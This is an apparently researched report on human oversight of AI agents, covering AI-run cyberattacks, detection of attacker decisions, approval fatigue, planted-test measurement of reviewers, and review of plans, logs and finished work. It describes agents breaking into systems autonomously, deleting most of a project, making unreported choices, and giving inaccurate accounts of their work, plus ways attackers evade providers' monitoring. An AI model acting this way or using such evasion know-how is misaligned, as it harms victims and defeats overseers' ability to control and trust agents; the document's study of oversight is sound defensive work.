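Otto reports that Google believes no person took part at any stage of the intrusion, but the evidence Google has described supports a narrower claim. Google says the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a flaw and using it. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the automation extended to gaining unauthorised access. Investigators also found scripts for use after a break-in, but it isn't clear that these ran unattended too.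 Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously to the same magazine, as going from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

Only the human approval step between surveying a target and breaking in, which GTG-1002 had kept, clearly disappeared. An attacker who tries a flaw on many websites loses little when one attempt fails, so has little reason to have a person approve each one. Such attackers can also tolerate many errors from the AI. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of two security fixes in October, and that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

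Spies who want one organisation's secrets can't risk as many failures, because the first may alert the victim. Costello thinks state-backed groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations. These groups also have the most reason to keep a person at the decision points, and may keep doing so even when the agents no longer need the help.

### Can defenders watch for attackers' decisions?

The few moments when attackers make decisions might seem a good place for defenders to focus. GTG-1002's operators paused to make decisions at much the same points in each campaign. A defender who could recognise these pauses would need to look for only a handful of events instead of thousands of commands.

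The victim, however, sees only what the agent does after an approval, not the approval itself. MITRE's entry on the GTG-1002 campaign lists 26 kinds of activity and mentions human approval in only one, where the operators reviewed the agent's summary before the data was exfiltrated. Much of the rest, such as logging in with stolen credentials or searching a database, happens on the victim's systems and can leave records there.

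A victim may be able to tell when a human attacker decides to hand control to an agent, because the pace of commands suddenly changes. Faisal reports that in the campaigns Dekel and Fakterman tracked, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was at the keyboard and 1.4 seconds once an agent had taken over. But by then the attacker is already inside, and there is no such change if an agent makes the first break-in itself.

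Pauses are harder to interpret because the victim can't tell what caused them. One of these campaigns lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands would take about three hours, so the agent must have been idle or working slowly for most of the 12 days. Some of the gaps may have occurred while a person read a report and decided what to do, and others may have come from slow commands or a break in the work.

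The company that runs the AI model is better placed because it can read approvals sent through its service. But an approval may be only a few words long, and professional security testers, who break into their clients' systems with permission, approve the same steps for legitimate reasons. In the GTG-1002 case, sustained activity led to detection, and Anthropic doesn't credit any of the approvals with exposing the attack. OpenAI also disabled an account that it linked to the operator in Unit 42's May session, after its safeguards had refused repeated requests.

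Some attackers avoid this scrutiny. The exploit_agent system used commercial models, but also models running on the attackers' own or rented machines, where AI companies can't read what passes through them. The ransom attacker used several companies' models at once, so each company would have seen only part of the activity. Investigators who find an exposed server can reconstruct many of the decisions, but usually after the damage is done.

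Defenders do better to watch for an attack moving from one phase to the next. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people made their decisions around the points where the agent went from reconnaissance to breaking in, began using stolen credentials on other systems, and was about to send collected data out. The victim can observe these changes whether or not anyone approved them. An alert on an account's first use in an unfamiliar part of the network would work equally well with or without a person supervising the agent. It could also catch an agent that breaks in when nobody intended an attack, as AI companies' own test agents have done.

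Defenders can still use the attackers' decisions to choose which changes to watch, because those decisions show where the attackers thought the stakes were rising. But the choice of target leaves no trace on the victim's systems, and GTG-1002's agents had collected and sorted the data before anyone approved taking it. A defender who watched only for data leaving would miss hours of earlier activity. Alerts on phase changes also produce false alarms, since administrators routinely open new connections and move large amounts of data.

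### What defenders lose when the person disappears

Removing the approvals saves attackers little working time. In Anthropic's two examples, the reviews took at most about 14% of the total, and most of the gain in speed had already come from giving the other work to agents. The waiting before a review may matter more. Agents at Anthropic spend most of their elapsed session time waiting for a person, and attackers' agents may wait too. If an agent finishes its survey while the operator is asleep, the defender has until morning to notice, unless the attacker has removed the approval step.

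Without that delay, an attack can move from one phase to the next in minutes. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an August campaign, probably AI-assisted, that hit hundreds of organisations. At one organisation, the attackers went from a first foothold to control of the network's administrator account within minutes. If the victim's rules require a manager to approve disconnecting a machine, the slowest human decision is now on the defender's side. Alerts on phase changes will often need to trigger an automatic response, such as suspending an account until someone has reviewed it.

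Faisal says agents are also making attacks harder to attribute because they write new code for each victim. When a person carries out attacks, their habits and preferred tools can link one attack to another. The people who set up an agent system still leave clues, such as the Russian comment in exploit_agent, but investigators usually find these clues on the attacker's server, which the victim can't access.

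For now, agents partly offset this by leaving conspicuous traces. In more than half of the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, the agents' scripts contained notes explaining their reasoning. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes similar notes in JadePuffer, a ransom attack from mid-2026, and points out that human attackers rarely document their intentions this way. Riley also reports that unrestricted agents leave a trail that makes them easier to detect. This advantage may not last, since an attacker can tell an agent to leave out the notes or work more slowly.

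Decoys rely less on such habits. A decoy is a fake key or file that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so it should cause few false alarms, and defenders don't need to recognise a human decision for it to work. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of an attack framework called ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and tested only one framework, so the result is little evidence of how well decoys work against attackers who expect them. Such an attacker could instruct an agent to be more suspicious of what it finds, though the extra checking would slow it down.

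## What happens when people approve every action

GTG-1002's operators had to give only a handful of approvals in each campaign. According to Anthropic, a developer who reviews every permission prompt can face dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Reading each one carefully would give the developer very close control over an agent, but few people keep that up. Researchers had seen attention to other kinds of warnings decline in the same way long before coding agents existed.

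### How approval fatigue arises

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. One explanation is that the brain forms a model of a warning when it first sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks similar, the person relies on the model and pays little attention to the warning, even if its text has changed.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured the effect in daily life. They had 102 students install and rank apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on those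 permissions. The students also knew they could lose course credit if they broke the rule too often.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Even so, those whose warnings always looked the same went from rejecting 87% of the risky apps to rejecting 55%. For students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only to 76%. Students were also more careful after a day or more without warnings.

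In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns clinicians about drug interactions or overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts, often with good reason. Ancker and colleagues investigated whether clinicians stop responding because they have too much to process at once or because each alert loses its effect over time. Reducing the number of alerts would address the first cause, while making them look new would address the second.

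The study covered 112 primary care clinicians and about 1.6 million alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and it was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no decline over time in responses to newly introduced reminders, but they could test only six. The clinicians differed in other ways, so the study can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

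A coding agent creates both conditions because it prompts many times during one task and the prompts look almost identical. They also arrive at a bad time, while the developer is thinking about the task. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

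Permission prompts are also weaker signals of danger than medical alerts. Hospital software shows an alert when a rule detects a possible problem. An agent's harness may show a prompt just because no rule allows the command, so most prompts don't indicate a problem.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported a figure of 97%. It suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, although it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. By contrast, it reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

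Suppose a developer answers 2,000 prompts, two of which are for dangerous commands, and rejects 60. The approval rate is 97% whether the rejections include both dangerous commands or neither. People may reject a command for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

| How the developer decides | Prompts rejected | Dangerous commands stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
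| Recognises both dangerous commands and also rejects 58 harmless ones | 60 | 2 of 2 | 97% |
| Rejects 60 harmless commands and never considers danger | 60 | 0 of 2 | 97% |
| Rejects only dangerous commands | 2 | 2 of 2 | 99.9% |

A developer who rejected 60 prompts at random would also have a 97% approval rate, and would have a 94% chance of approving both dangerous commands. The perfect reviewer in the last row would approve a larger share of prompts than Claude Code's users do. A rise from 93% to 97% could therefore mean that people became less careful, or that the agent proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

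An experimenter can measure the miss rate by planting a dangerous command.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to take part in a coding study in an environment built for that purpose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose.

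Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
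| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. For people who review as these testers did, a prompt for every action would add very little protection on top of auto mode.

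Testers rejected about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Since testers missed about 83% even at the start, fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, failed to understand the commands, or not thought of security as part of the job.

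The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, and a tester who approves a destructive command in a disposable environment isn't being especially reckless. The students in the app-store experiment, who were protecting their own phones and knew exactly what to refuse, started at 87%. Developers working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the testers' results can't show how much more.

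Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline, because the stakes didn't change during the session. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the planted command after 50 prompts, or whether it assigned the timing at random. People who click quickly might reach 50 prompts more often, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

Anthropic designed the test, chose the commands and sells the automated check that performed better. It published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default. It gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for the testers or the classifier, so the comparison shows which reviewer let through fewer dangerous commands but not which would be better to work with. Still, the gap is so large that if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would miss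 almost half.

Anthropic also studied real use, where people had something to lose. It had a model rate how much harm the agent did, and whether the user had asked for it, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

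People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed a third of these overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk.

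The game differed from Anthropic's experiment in its players, commands and time pressure, so the results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command if they expect one. In real work, dangerous commands are rare and come without warning.

Neither source shows whether some people are reliably good at catching bad commands. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command, so the result could come from a careful minority or from everyone paying attention occasionally. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but a typical run had only about ten commands, three or four of them threats. A player with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch all three about 30% of the time, or all four about 20% of the time, so many of those players could have been lucky. Some had also blocked nearly everything. Only 20.8% of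 players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive developer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had caused confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or flaws with no demonstrated effect.

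One of their examples is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains, and the prompt shows none of that code. In another, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of linked commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future.

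Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set actions to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Six reports fall into both groups. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but the reports can't establish it, since users may turn prompts off for other reasons. Public reports also leave out cases where someone read a prompt and prevented damage, so they can't show how often prompts work.

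Other products have this problem too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most approval prompts show the raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" Products tend to show more detail only for whole plans and for file edits, where the user can compare the old and new text. Users may reject plans far more often than commands partly because they can understand what a plan proposes.

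Another difficulty, raised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), is that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to upload a report to a site that the whole company can read. The command may be clear, but to judge it, the developer would also have to remember that the agent copied customers' addresses into the report 20 steps earlier.

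Many developers look at only part of the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they check which file the request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. These shortcuts are reasonable for a file edit but don't help much with a script whose effects depend on other files. Changing a prompt's colour or layout, which helped the students in the app-store experiment, might make developers pay attention again, but it wouldn't show them what setup.py does.

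*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes showing users the effects of a command instead of its text. The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them, and requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a login key. They have an interest in showing that command prompts work poorly, but their approach does address cases where users can't tell from the text what a command will do. It wouldn't help with emails or payments, which have to be right before they are sent.

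### How people avoid the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster. Developers can also spend many hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they catch. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer catches 13.6% of those, they answer about 7,400 prompts per catch. That takes about ten hours at five seconds a prompt, or about 28 hours at the 5% catch rate from late in the testers' sessions.

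Many users respond by writing rules that let commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are narrow and sensible, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests.

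Other users write rules that effectively remove the approval step. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent allowed to run any Python code can use it to delete a file even if the user has blocked the usual delete command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had almost completely removed the approval step, but if they cover only rule writers, about half had.

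A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, in which the harness asks for no approval and no classifier reviews the actions. Anthropic also says that 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who turned off every check with users who got tired of approving the same test command.

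OpenAI has the same concern about Codex. Trębacz and colleagues argue that approval requests for mundane network calls and simple scripts frustrate users, who then switch to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made this argument while introducing an automated reviewer, but the independent reports contain similar cases. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

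A strict approval gate can protect users less than a more permissive one if they switch the strict one off. The strictness of a default setting is a poor guide to safety unless the vendor also knows how many users keep it.

Asking less often would reduce the temptation. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The same cut would reduce the 2,000 prompts in the example to 320. If both dangerous commands were still among them, one prompt in 160 would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and the developer would have more time to review each prompt. But the students in the app-store experiment stopped heeding warnings at fewer than five a day, so reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to keep people attentive by itself.

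### How to tell whether a gate works

A company may require a person to approve every action and still not know whether anyone is checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that banks find out from how people behave when asked for approval. It sorts agents into tiers by how much they do alone. In one tier, a person approves every material action. A loan agent in this tier might check an applicant's credit and fill in the application, but wait for approval each time before writing to the bank's systems.

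Under the proposal, a bank could claim this tier only if its records show that the approvals are substantive. If reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent in the next tier, which covers agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when uncertain, even if the agent's settings require approval for every action.

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest checking whether the screen shows what the action affects and its consequences. These records are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Two seconds is enough to review a command that lists the files in a folder but far too little for a long script, so an average approval time means little unless it accounts for the difficulty of the requests. A long approval time can also mislead, because a reviewer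 may leave a prompt open over lunch and then approve it without reading it.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

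Meanwhile, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the requests were probably waiting longer in a queue rather than being reviewed more carefully, and that habituation best explains the full pattern. They acknowledge that the agents' code may also have improved, which would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They had no direct measure of code quality.

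Planted test actions avoid that problem because the tester knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting a proposal that is clearly wrong but harmless, and blocking it if the reviewer approves it. In the loan example, the test might be an application with the wrong income filled in. The share of planted errors that reviewers approve estimates the miss rate directly. The bank would also need to check a sample of ordinary rejections, since a reviewer who refused everything would pass every planted test.

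Estimating a reviewer's miss rate takes many tests. A reviewer who misses 14% of dangerous actions still has about a one-in-20 chance of catching all 20 in a test that plants 20 of them. To be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, a bank would need about 300 tests without a miss. It could spread these across a team, but the result would then describe the team as a whole, and one person who approves everything could go unnoticed.

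Frequent tests also change the behaviour they measure. If a bank planted 40 errors among the 2,000 prompts in the earlier example, reviewers would see bad proposals about 20 times as often as usual. They would probably become more alert, as the players in Wauters' game had reason to be. That added alertness might alone justify the tests, but the measured miss rate would apply only while they continued. Planted errors also need to resemble the agent's actual mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

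Nobody has yet shown that the method works for AI agents in banks. Hsu and colleagues say it is still unknown which patterns in approval records indicate careful review, and whether results on planted tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. A reviewer who could be fired for missing one test would have good reason to reject anything doubtful. This would improve their test score but block more of the agent's legitimate work.

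## What people notice in plans, logs and finished work

An agent could ask people less often, but about something larger, such as a whole plan or a finished piece of work. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions.

The 39% rejection rate for plans may equally show that people have more preferences about plans than about commands. Few developers have an opinion about the command that runs a project's tests, but two good developers may disagree about how to organise new code. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it. If every user eventually approved a plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rounds of changes for every three plans approved. Some users probably turned on plan mode because they wanted a say in the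 design.

These rejections are useful because they bring the work closer to what the user wants, but they don't show that people find mistakes. A user who rejects 39 of 100 plans over taste could still approve every plan that contains a security flaw. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans. It tested people with planted dangerous commands, but its announcement doesn't describe a similar test with flawed plans.

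### Treating the plan as a record of the work

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers often assume it will. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them also at Microsoft. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of how the agent had worked, and checked it instead of much of the code. One said, "I don't care what it does in between," referring to the steps from plan to result.

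Developers have good reasons to put effort into plans. One now settles the requirements, the technical specification and the implementation plan before the agent writes any code, after learning that an agent left alone could make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. This should prevent some conflicts, but someone still has to check that the agent kept to the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how often agents departed from their plans, so the interviews can't show how risky it is to assume that agents follow them.

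An agent can also follow a plan and get the details wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the values the agent later gives to a tool, such as the wrong customer number in a refund. One of the developers described a similar gap, in which an agent may add a planned stop for a break to a travel program without realising that the program needs a setting for how long the stop lasts.

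The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who looked at its reasoning mostly skimmed it. People interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also skipped the reasoning because it took too much time or attention. One felt that following it closely would turn them from a user of the AI into its maintainer. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers in their study could manage without live monitoring because they gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly. The developers' habits may be a poor guide to overseeing a run that lasts several hours.

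Developers did most of their checking at the end, where they used other shortcuts. They took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and deferred to the agent on subjects they knew little about. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they all "looked legit". Another developer read and approved every line in important systems because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Such reviews are slow, and the developer may have to start again if the agent changes other parts of the code while fixing a problem.

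### Mistakes that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find mistakes when nothing has visibly failed. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

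Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most of those who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
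| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. To find the defect, a participant had to consider that refunds might be handled incorrectly.

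People rarely knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success, so asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much in identifying weak reviews. Review time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

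Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using agents did no better than those with less.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but seeing a mistake they had missed probably helped too.

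A visible failure may have a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that one success was enough to relax them again. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people. If their alertness had simply worn off, the fix rate should also have returned to about 39%, its level before any visible failure, instead of falling to 9%.

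We can't tell from the study how many defects developers miss in ordinary work. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different set of defects would have given a different total. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. But the agent's code was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most developers do.

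### Mistakes in the agent's own account

When an agent gathers information from websites, the user often has no tests to run and relies instead on a log of the agent's actions, usually with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, the research system in which a person and an agent plan together.

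In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got to the correct answer. In another task, a participant read and believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, but the order contained only two of them.

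The agent decided to estimate the price without asking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that asking about every such choice would overburden users, but a choice left deep in a log is easy to miss. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) offers a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices the agent never showed the user, along with the evidence a person would need to check them.

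The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows clearly that the agent took sensible steps, but an error in one of them is hard to see.

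For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to evidence in the log. Twelve new participants judged answers with this interface and with one modelled on the original. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the other, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48. Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

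The new interface cut the average time people took to catch a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But when they missed one, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, though the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants. One likely cause is that the researchers based the marks beside each requirement on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the user saw a green tick. A summary based on the agent's account repeats its mistakes in a form that is quicker to read and easier to believe.

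### Approving what the agent asks about

In these studies the reviewer had to find the problem. An agent can make that easier by stopping at the doubtful step, but the person may still approve it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a data-sharing consent box that was already ticked. The 22 participants completed eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could approve its actions by letting the recording continue or reject them by skipping the task.

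According to the paper's text, people avoided the manipulation more often on 14 of the 16 sites when overseeing Operator, but its table shows improvement on only 10, no change on four and worse results on two. Overseers often succeeded by ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't noticed the manipulation.

Much of this success may be due to Operator. In an earlier test without a person, it had avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. Overseers did worst on those five sites, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 90% on every other site. Only about a dozen people saw each recording, and the recordings may have differed from the earlier test. Still, the results suggest that Operator stopped at the right moments and that people often told it to go ahead.

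Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several considered only the product it had selected, and one "did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions without explaining them. People were slightly less likely to report noticing a manipulative design when overseeing the agent than when working alone. An agent that stops before a purchase has already decided what the person will see, so the person may have less choice than it seems.

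Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of planted commands, while the programmers fixed 39% of silent defects and participants in the third Magentic-UI study caught 54% of wrong answers. But the programmers and the Magentic-UI participants also had more reason to look for mistakes. The programmers had a warning that the checks were incomplete, and the Magentic-UI participants' only job was to judge whether answers were correct, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know what the study was measuring. None of these studies had people judge the same mistakes both one action at a time and as part of a finished result, so they can't show that people judge finished results better than single actions.

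### What people lose when they seldom act

The strongest argument against rare decision points is that people may become worse at making the decisions. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

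Dhanorkar and colleagues found an everyday example of lost awareness. One developer took a long time to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code that an agent had written, because they first had to understand the code. Someone who has to judge a serious fault in such code, perhaps under time pressure, also has to understand it first.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, see enough of its actions and have enough control over it to act before a small error grows. An approval gate gives the person control, but it doesn't teach them about the system or show them what happened earlier.

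In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a target in cluttered images missed it far more often and gave up sooner when it was rarely there. Airport baggage screeners face this problem, and a developer reviewing an agent's mostly correct code may face a similar one, although reading code requires more reasoning than spotting an object.

These two findings have opposite implications for how often an agent should ask. Missed rare targets are a reason to ask less often, provided an automated check removes mostly harmless requests. The dangerous ones then make up a larger share of those that remain and should be harder to miss. Bainbridge's irony is a reason not to reduce the requests too much, because a person who handles fewer cases also knows less about the work around each one.

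Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that current agents weaken the attention, judgment and expertise that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their view, developers should give the needs of the person overseeing an agent as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

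Their evidence that people lose skills comes mostly from other uses of AI, including a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and another that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite personal accounts from people who found overseeing coding agents dull. These are good reasons for concern, but they don't measure how the same people's oversight of agents changes over months or years. Some of the evidence on agents comes from the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote.

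The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues only partly supports the argument that delegating work to agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Better programmers found more silent defects, so losing programming skill should make oversight worse. But participants who often delegated work to agents found about as many defects as those who didn't. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often than new users, which doesn't suggest that they have become passive. Neither result rules out a slow decline in skill, because the experiment was small and neither study measured how people's skills changed.

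### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining remedies built into the agent with others for the organisations that use it. One remedy is deliberate friction, which makes a person think before approving. For example, a reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

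The main evidence for friction is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which steps of this kind made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. People also tended to dislike the versions that helped them most. The experiment used single recommendations, which are easier to judge than a long series of actions. Friction also takes time, and a developer who has to type a reason for every harmless command will soon type anything to dismiss the prompt. It therefore suits a few important decisions much better than dozens of permission prompts a day.

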